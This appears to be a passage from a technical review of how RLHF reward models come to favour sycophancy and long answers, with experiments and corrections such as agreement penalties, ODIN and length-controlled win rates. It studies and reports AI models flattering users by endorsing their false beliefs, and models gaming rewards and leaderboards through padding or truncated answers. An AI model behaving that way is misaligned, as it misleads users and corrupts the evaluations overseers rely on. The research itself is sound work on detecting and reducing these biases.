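Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three datasets. On moral or interpersonal claims that their grader marked as invalid, the difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, where crowd-workers play the part of a user. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, it was −2.3 points. They suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the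 answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt. The gap between the Arena and hh-rlhf suggests that putting raters in the user's position does not by itself produce a large bias.

People who rate their own conversations do seem to dislike being challenged. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini under one of four sets of instructions. On a separate test of truthfulness under pushback, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. But participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions told to be agreeable did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, which suggests that users penalized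 dissent more than they rewarded extra agreement. The study had no outside raters for comparison, and its topics were matters of opinion, so it cannot show whether shared factual mistakes have the effect the conjecture proposes.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the covariance result. For an answer y, let U(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the starting model scores no higher. If y is one of N draws, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). Assuming there are no ties for first place, the change in the probability of agreement is

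N · Cov₀(A, U^(N−1)).

The formula depends only on how the answers rank by reward, not on the size of the gaps between them. In the worked example, suppose tiny random differences in reward break the ties within each group. Best-of-N then returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one draw agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. A reward gap of 0.01 would give the same percentages as a gap of 0.5, as long as the random differences were smaller than 0.01.

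The size of the gap matters again when rewards vary within each group. If each group's rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0.5 apart, then with N = 2 agreement rises from 30% to 36%, compared with 51% if the groups did not overlap. A tilt that is small relative to the ordinary variation between answers therefore needs more draws to have the same effect.

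Best-of-N and KL-regularized training often lead to similar policies. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the two converge as outputs get longer and N grows exponentially with their length. But for short answers, or prompts with few plausible answers, N can be a misleading measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual formula gives a divergence of 5.9 for N = 1,000. If the starting model had only two possible answers and gave the agreeing one 30% of the time, the true divergence could not exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.2. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a case where the gap between the formula and the true value has no upper limit.

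### When stronger optimization reverses the drift

The tilt reliably gives the direction of the drift only when optimization is weak or rewards vary little within each group. When optimization is stronger (larger β), a few answers with very high rewards can dominate their group's exponential average.

Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 3, perhaps because it defends the user's mistake unusually eloquently. The average reward of the agreeing answers is 0.15, so the tilt favours correction by 0.85 points. Agreement starts at 30% and falls to 24% at β = 1, but it rises to 55% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 4, because the rare answer's weight grows as e^(3β) and the corrections' weight only as e^β. Shapira and colleagues give the same construction with the groups exchanged, so that agreement first rises and then falls.

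This case is an exception to the rule that β only scales an effect whose direction is already settled. A developer who measured the average tilt, or tested the model after light training, would wrongly expect strong training to reduce sycophancy. Those who blame the strength of optimization are partly right here, because the same reward gives opposite results at different strengths. But the error is still in the reward, which overrates one agreeing answer in twenty.

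More extreme rewards could make the KL penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that huge values are far more common than in a bell curve. With such errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model. The exponential averages m₁ and m₀ may then be infinite, in which case they can't be meaningfully compared. When Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in actual reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. That makes the worst case less of a concern, but the direction can reverse even without heavy tails, as it does in the example with one answer in twenty.

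### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such tilts in public reward models. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set by Sharma and colleagues that adds a user's opinion to existing quiz questions. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user doubts an answer the model has already given and asks whether the model is sure.

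For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned the model's first answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts. But these percentages don't account for the size of each score gap, so we can't tell from them whether overall sycophancy would rise. A few prompts with large gaps could outweigh many with small ones.

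The measured gaps may also reflect differences in tone and length, not only agreement. An answer written to support the user may sound more encouraging, and one written to justify a correction may be longer. The researchers note that they did not control for length or the strength of sentiment, so a reward model that scored long or cheerful answers higher could have pushed the estimates in either direction. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly. In one, the user asks what the model's favourite colour is and guesses blue.

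For the best-of-N experiment, the researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, which correctly predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall as N grew. Some match was likely because best-of-N selects by the same reward that the researchers used to sort the prompts. But they had measured the gap on one model's instructed answers and then selected among ordinary answers from another model, a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA 3. The tilt therefore did carry over from one set of answers to another.

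They also compared the LLaMA model with a version that other developers had trained further using PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the reward used in that training need not have had the tilts measured here. Yao and colleagues also argue that a count of changed answers combines two effects, how far a user's claim moves a model and how confident the model was in its answer beforehand, and that post-training mostly alters the confidence. If so, a PPO-trained model could change its answers more often because it was less confident to begin with.

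Results with other reward models point the same way. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), selecting answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, increased sycophancy while reducing two other kinds of misbehaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward deliberately, using a language model to turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rubrics. One version of each rubric emphasized the value and another suppressed it. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the resulting scores with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasized rubrics than with the suppressed ones. The researchers had picked values likely to favour sycophancy; among values picked at random, some increased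 it and others reduced it. The effect is small, but it comes from changing the reward while keeping the training method the same.

### The smallest penalty that prevents the drift

If the reward tilt is the problem, the obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of this penalty. They require that training not make the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. Among policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

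The solution is ordinary RLHF with the reward r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y). The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds of agreement return to their starting value when e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. This gives

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if the original reward already makes agreement less common. Because the penalty lowers every agreeing answer equally, it preserves whatever training has taught the model about choosing among corrections, or among agreeing answers. In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5β), and the penalty is 0.5 at every β. In the example with the rare high score, the right penalty is zero at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 4, so a developer would have to recalculate it for stronger training.

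The condition is modest because it allows a model that starts out endorsing false beliefs 30% of the time to continue at that rate. Separate penalties for each prompt would take a lot of work to set and might not transfer to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, set so that sycophancy doesn't rise on average. It can still rise on some of those prompts. For example, a model might be trained at β = 4 on two equally common kinds of prompt, with a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of agreement on the first and 0.5 in favour of correction on the second. A shared penalty of about 0.21 keeps average agreement at 30%, but the model then agrees 58% of the time on the first kind and about 2% on the second.

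Both versions require a developer to know which prompts contain false beliefs and to detect agreement in the answers. The detector might be another language model or a linear probe, and it has to recognize subtle endorsements, such as a selective choice of facts. If it makes systematic mistakes, training may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they leave measuring its benefits to future work. As they note, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a probe's agreement score from the reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes GRPO training that combines an agreement penalty with rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence. Shapira and colleagues' proof that their penalty is minimal concerns distance from the RLHF policy, not harm, so the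 penalty could still make another fault worse, as *Reward Bias Substitution* documents for a length penalty.

### Length under the same equation

The covariance formula holds for any bounded feature, so g can be the number of words in an answer. Average length increases if longer answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr). For small β, the change is about β times the covariance between length and reward.

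Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for every 100 words, and the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. The covariance between reward and length is 0.001 × 100², or 10, so training adds 10 words to the average answer at β = 1 and 40 words at β = 4. If the standard deviation were 300 words, the same reward would add 90 and 360 words. The effect of a length tilt therefore depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length, and a model that always wrote exactly 200 words would not change.

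Under the formula, a reward for accuracy alone will also lengthen answers if the longer ones are more accurate. So an increase in length after training isn't enough to show that the reward has a length bias. A rule that forbids any increase also makes less sense for length than for agreement with false beliefs, because some of the added words may be explanation that the user needed, whereas endorsing more errors is always a loss.

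The link from labels to reward is also less certain for length. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested gave higher scores to longer answers, even though their training labels showed no obvious preference for length. If the models also score the policy's own longer answers higher, the covariance formula would still predict that training on those rewards makes answers longer. But something other than a direct preference for length in the labels would have to be part of the cause.

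## How much of what RLHF appeared to gain was length?

Longer answers accounted for 98% of RLHF's reward gain in one 2023 experiment, about three quarters in a second and about half in a third. The automatic judges that rated the trained models as better also tended to give longer answers higher scores, so some of the improvement developers reported in those years may have come from how they measured it. It is hard to say how much, because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted.

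### Reward gained by writing more

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, using PPO at β = 25. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted one as the winner. RLCD is synthetic. A language model wrote both replies, with hidden instructions that made one less helpful, and the more helpful reply counts as the winner.

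The table gives lengths in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The win rates come from a simulated panel of twelve annotators built on OpenAI's models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
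| Average length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The human raters behind WebGPT only slightly favoured longer answers, but even before PPO began, the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. It predicted held-out choices only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

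To see how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. The overall average can rise even if no bin improves. Suppose answers of 100 tokens score 0 and answers of 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, entirely because of length. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from length, with improvements within bins contributing 0.02 of the total 0.82.

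These shares are rough. On WebGPT and Stack, training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins contained many answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty (β of about 8), which kept the lengths closer together, the share gained at equal length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's answers were also close to the 256-token limit from the start, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

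When a model earns more reward by writing longer answers, those answers can still be better. One WebGPT question asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why a magnet could not separate the other mixtures. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The model gave one sentence about muscle memory before training, and afterwards a long paragraph concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

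### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

This reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length L, whatever the answer says. L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Models trained this way beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned rewards did (last two rows of the table). Judged by these win rates, what the reward models learned besides length from about 160,000 comparisons added almost nothing.

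Even if the simulated annotators prefer long answers, that doesn't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens, yet those answers won only 48% of the time. RLCD showed the same pattern. Training on length must therefore have changed something about the answers besides their length.

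The KL penalty probably played a part. Without it, the models rewarded for length wrote much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing more. If they are right, a reward for length can make answers more informative even though it doesn't measure information.

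### Which part of the pipeline lengthened the answers

The researchers also tried to stop the growth in length by changing either PPO or the reward model's data. The changes to PPO were a stronger KL penalty, leaving long answers out of training, subtracting a penalty for length, and rescaling each reward by the recent average and standard deviation. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means the study reports no result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

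| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Pairs balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
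| Only low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO kept answers as short as they were before training. But on WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed about 100 of the 130 tokens PPO had added, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as much. Most of the extra length on that dataset therefore seems to have had no value, even to judges who may favour long answers.

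Balancing the preference pairs by length had the clearest effect. The researchers dropped pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer was preferred half the time. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those of standard PPO. Weakening the optimisation with a stronger KL penalty had barely shortened the answers and had lowered the win rate. This supports the view that which answers receive high reward matters more than how strongly training optimises for that reward.

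Balancing failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model was right only 52.6% of the time after balancing, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to a different prompt, lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. But PPO with the resulting reward models produced shorter answers than standard PPO only on WebGPT.

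To find out why balancing could fail, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs through five passes over the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The longer answer was the preferred one in most of the pairs the model scored confidently, and the shorter answer was preferred in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore make the reward model rely on length even when the dataset as a whole is balanced. The theory that the length bias in the reward equals the length bias in the labels assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, and neither assumption held here.

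PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. When the researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with that reward did not make answers longer. The experiments used small models and short training runs, and reward models have changed since 2023. Some recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested give verbose answers lower scores.

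### Correcting the win rate for length

If judges favour length, a higher win rate may only mean that a model writes longer answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, which serve as the baseline. Its developers originally didn't correct for length because people had shown similar biases in the data the developers examined. The test later became a public leaderboard, where models could rise in the ranking by writing more.

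Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γₓ).

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, d is how many more characters or tokens its answer contains, and s is the standard deviation of d. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is the difference in how the two models handle that difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with d set to zero.

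For an instruction of ordinary difficulty, the last term is zero. If θ is −0.4 and φ is 0.8, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gains 0.61 from the length term and wins 55% of the time. If its answer is one standard deviation shorter, the model wins 27% of the time. The length-controlled win rate is 40% in both cases. Because of the tanh function, extra length has a diminishing effect, so going from one standard deviation longer to two would add only another 0.16 to the length term.

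Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimized for the judge's length bias.

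Dubois and colleagues also compared the results with the Chatbot Arena ranking. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). They treated the Arena's votes as an imperfect standard because its visitors may also reward surface features. If the improvement is real, it is probably because GPT-4 overvalued length even more than those visitors did.

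A model can also exploit the correction. When the researchers cut GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. It could not separate the effect of short answers from that of bad ones because the two always occurred together. The researchers then added a mild constraint on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

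### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

The Arena faced the same problem with human voters. Its leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry regression to all the votes, which gives each model one strength score. LMSYS, the group then running the site, described in its post *Does style matter?* (2024) how to add four measures of style to that regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each measure enters as the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B)/(A + B), so a 20-token gap counts for more between short answers (40 against 20) than between long ones (520 against 500).

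Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. A lead of one unit on the scaled length measure would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists had reflected longer answers. However, Movva and colleagues found a sizeable effect of formatting in Arena votes even after controlling for word count, and a simple count of lists and headings may miss some of that effect.

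Some models' places changed a great deal in August 2024, while the leader stayed the same:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length. It probably lost more votes because of its plain layout than because of its brevity, even though length matters more than formatting across all models.

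The corrected ranking has since become the standard one. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the leaderboard, lists style control as the default view of the text ranking of 28 October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also corrected for tone and emoji, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began correcting some votes in May 2026 for an answer's position on the screen and for whether its model came from the same company as earlier replies in the conversation. A rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time.

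### What a length control removes by mistake

Suppose one model wins 65% of comparisons because the judge favors padding, and another wins 65% because its longer answers explain steps that the baseline skips. If length predicts the wins equally well in both cases, a length control can move both models to 50%. This correctly removes the first model's advantage from padding, but it also hides a real improvement in the second. LMSYS gives a similar warning about reasoning questions, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

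Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the information that longer answers often contain. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they estimate with entropy, a statistical measure of information. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the text tripled in length but the information stayed the same, and the LLM judge preferred the original. It also marked down answers padded with broad, unrelated details. When they asked for a more detailed answer without repetition or unrelated details, both the measured information and the win rate rose.

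They then asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare AlpacaEval's usual baseline with answers that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions. The "quality" instruction was to write relevant, logical and richly detailed answers.

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 judge, uncorrected | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
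| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The uncorrected judge was closer to people's choices than the length-controlled one in every row. That alone doesn't count against the correction, because people may also favour length, and the length-controlled rate measures something different. The last column is more informative because people there compared each answer with a GPT-4 reference of similar length. The quality instruction still won 58.9% of the time, so about half of its original lead over 50% remained, whereas the regression had removed all of it.

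Even this comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4 wrote the references to fit a word range and may have padded some of them. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a reader needed the information. But the study helps explain why people usually rejected Bharadwaj and colleagues' lengthened answers. Those answers were meant to add only words, whereas Hu and colleagues' detailed answers added content. The GPT-4 judge still preferred references of about 700 words to those of about 900, so more content didn't always help.

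Matching lengths also gives a better estimate of what training achieved. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which made the answers about 40% longer. The table gives the gain in win rate in percentage points.

| Model size | Gain against the usual baseline | Gain against references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 |
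| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 |

By this count, 68 to 84% of the gain remains. But the models have low win rates and start from different levels on the two tests, so comparing percentage points overstates how much of the gain remains. In log-odds, 53 to 67% remains. Length explains a substantial share of the improvement in these models, but a much smaller share than it explains of the reward gain on WebGPT.

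### Length growth without a preference for length

Training methods can also lengthen answers in ways that do not depend on the labels. In DPO, the implicit reward depends on an answer's log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues from a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length.

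*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO lengthened answers on two human feedback datasets across a range of training settings. It linked the growth to answers unlike those in the training pairs, where no label constrains the implicit reward. Singhal and colleagues also saw answers grow under DPO on their three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. Each increase was smaller than under PPO. The labels in all three datasets slightly favour longer answers, so those runs can't show how much of the growth came from DPO itself.

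The case for an effect of the algorithm is cleaner when there are no preference labels. Developers often train models to reason with GRPO on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward depends only on correctness. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained in this way, answers grew steadily longer, which could mean that it was learning to think for longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that part of the growth may come from a division in GRPO's formula. GRPO spreads each answer's advantage A, its score relative to the group's average, over the answer's tokens, so each token receives a weight of

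A / (number of tokens in the answer).

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones get more encouragement per token. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on large updates, the result is the same as if the reward were the advantage divided by the answer's length. In that sense, the formula tilts the reward toward longer wrong answers, even though the checker doesn't score them higher.

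The suggested fix, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by each answer's length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists several other methods that do the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO tended to write longer answers when it was wrong than when it was correct. That fits the argument, but models may also write more on hard problems.

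Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each step of GRPO, so the effect there is minor. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that measures how far the policy has moved over whole answers instead of single tokens. The balance also depends on which answers a developer trains on. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on incorrect answers would push GRPO toward longer outputs, and training only on correct ones would push it toward shorter outputs.

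*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in many public implementations of PPO, including the software library that Singhal and colleagues used, so their runs may also have had this bias. The bias is unlikely to be the main reason their answers grew longer, because PPO did not lengthen answers when the reward was for harmlessness, and it shortened them on Stack once the preference pairs were balanced.

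## How far do corrections remove length bias?

The best corrections bring the overall correlation between reward and length close to zero. Models trained on the corrected rewards usually write shorter answers and win more often in comparisons that control for length. But a reward model with a correlation near zero can still score the longer answer higher on most questions. Some corrections also overshoot, so the reward model penalizes better answers for being more elaborate.

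Developers can correct for length bias while training the reward model, after it scores responses, or in the loss used to train the policy. The results from 2023 and 2024 come from models that developers have since replaced, but later methods use the same ideas.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

An ordinary reward model has one output, which mixes together everything that predicts the raters' choices. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, their sum has to predict which answer the raters chose:

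P(A preferred to B) = σ([r_Q(A) + r_L(A)] − [r_Q(B) + r_L(B)]).

This formula doesn't determine which output should carry the length bias. An additional loss does, calculated over each batch of answers:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L rises linearly with length and r_Q has no linear relation to it. Another term keeps the weight vectors of the two outputs at right angles, so the outputs use different directions in the network's activations. After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q.

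The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model and about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The correction looks less complete when the held-out pairs are split by length. The corrected model agreed with raters 82% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45% when they preferred the shorter one. The uncorrected model's figures were 87% and 39%. Since raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the corrected model must have picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% before the correction. This probably doesn't match the correlation because the correlation pools answers to all prompts, whereas each pair compares two answers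 to the same prompt. Training a policy also depends on comparisons within a prompt, so the 73% figure is more relevant than the correlation.

Chen and colleagues then trained many policies and compared them at equal average length, so that none could win by writing more. GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred the policies trained on r_Q to those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. The students had instructions to value brevity, but the matched lengths limit how much that could matter. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy trained on r_Q scored 34.6%, and one trained on the ordinary reward scored 33.9%. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point.

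An earlier method, from *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), does not measure length. The researchers trained a large reward model jointly with a much smaller one as a product of experts, meaning that the loss depends on the two models' combined prediction. The small model had 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its inputs, so they expected it to learn crude patterns such as length.

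Suppose the small model scores the winning answer two points higher because that answer is longer. If the two models' scores are added together, the combined prediction gives that answer an 88% chance of winning before the large model contributes anything, and the pair changes the large model only about a quarter as much as it otherwise would. The large model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose outcome length doesn't explain. After training, the developer discards the small model.

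The correction removed only part of the length bias. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for a reward model built on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and from 0.39 to 0.24 for one built on BLOOMZ. PPO with the ordinary reward raised the average length of the Alpaca model's answers from 513 to 689, and the correction reduced that to 586. People preferred the corrected model's answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias. It may also remove useful signals, because the small model could learn other simple patterns, such as whether an answer addresses the question.

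### Fitting a curve instead of a line

The correlation in ODIN's loss captures only linear relationships between length and reward. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens received rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation would be zero, but training would still push answers toward 100 tokens.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The method starts with an ordinary reward model, then alternates between training the network and training the reward model every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Alternating lets the network adjust as the relationship between length and reward changes.

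The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. With a bias of this shape, a fixed penalty per token that was right for short answers would be too harsh on long ones.

On pairs from hh-rlhf, a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B and corrected with bias fitting was right 73.6% of the time when raters preferred the longer answer and 65.7% when they preferred the shorter one, compared with 80.7% and 56.9% without the correction. These accuracies imply that the share of pairs in which the model picked the longer answer fell from about 65% to 57%, close to the raters' 58%. By the same calculation, ODIN on the same data left the share at about 63%. With Gemma2-9B, bias fitting lowered it from about 69% to 54%, slightly below the raters' share.

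Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models in place of human raters to label pairs for DPO. With the corrected labels, the Qwen model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 17.4% to 19.0%.

### Subtracting a length curve from finished scores

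Retraining a reward model is expensive, and developers often use one that someone else trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the scores afterwards. The method treats each reward as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. It estimates the bias by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored answers, giving the most weight at each point to answers of similar length. It then subtracts the curve from the scores.

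Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a reward of 2.6, while answer B has 900 characters and a reward of 2.2. The average reward is 2.3 for answers of about A's length and 1.5 for answers of about B's length. Subtracting these averages leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.7, so the correction turns A's 0.4-point lead into a lead of the same size for B.

A simpler correction subtracts a fixed amount per character, commonly 0.001. It would also reverse this result, since A would lose 0.9 points more than B. But reward models use different scales. If every score were 100 times larger, A would lead by 40 points and the penalty would make no practical difference, whereas the fitted curve would scale with the scores.

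Across 33 reward models, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, and the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21. The researchers fitted the curve to the same answers they used to measure the correlation, so a value near zero was expected. The effect on accuracy is better evidence. With the curve, RewardBench scores rose by 3.1 points on average and the worst-affected model lost about one point, so the curve mostly removed error on that test.

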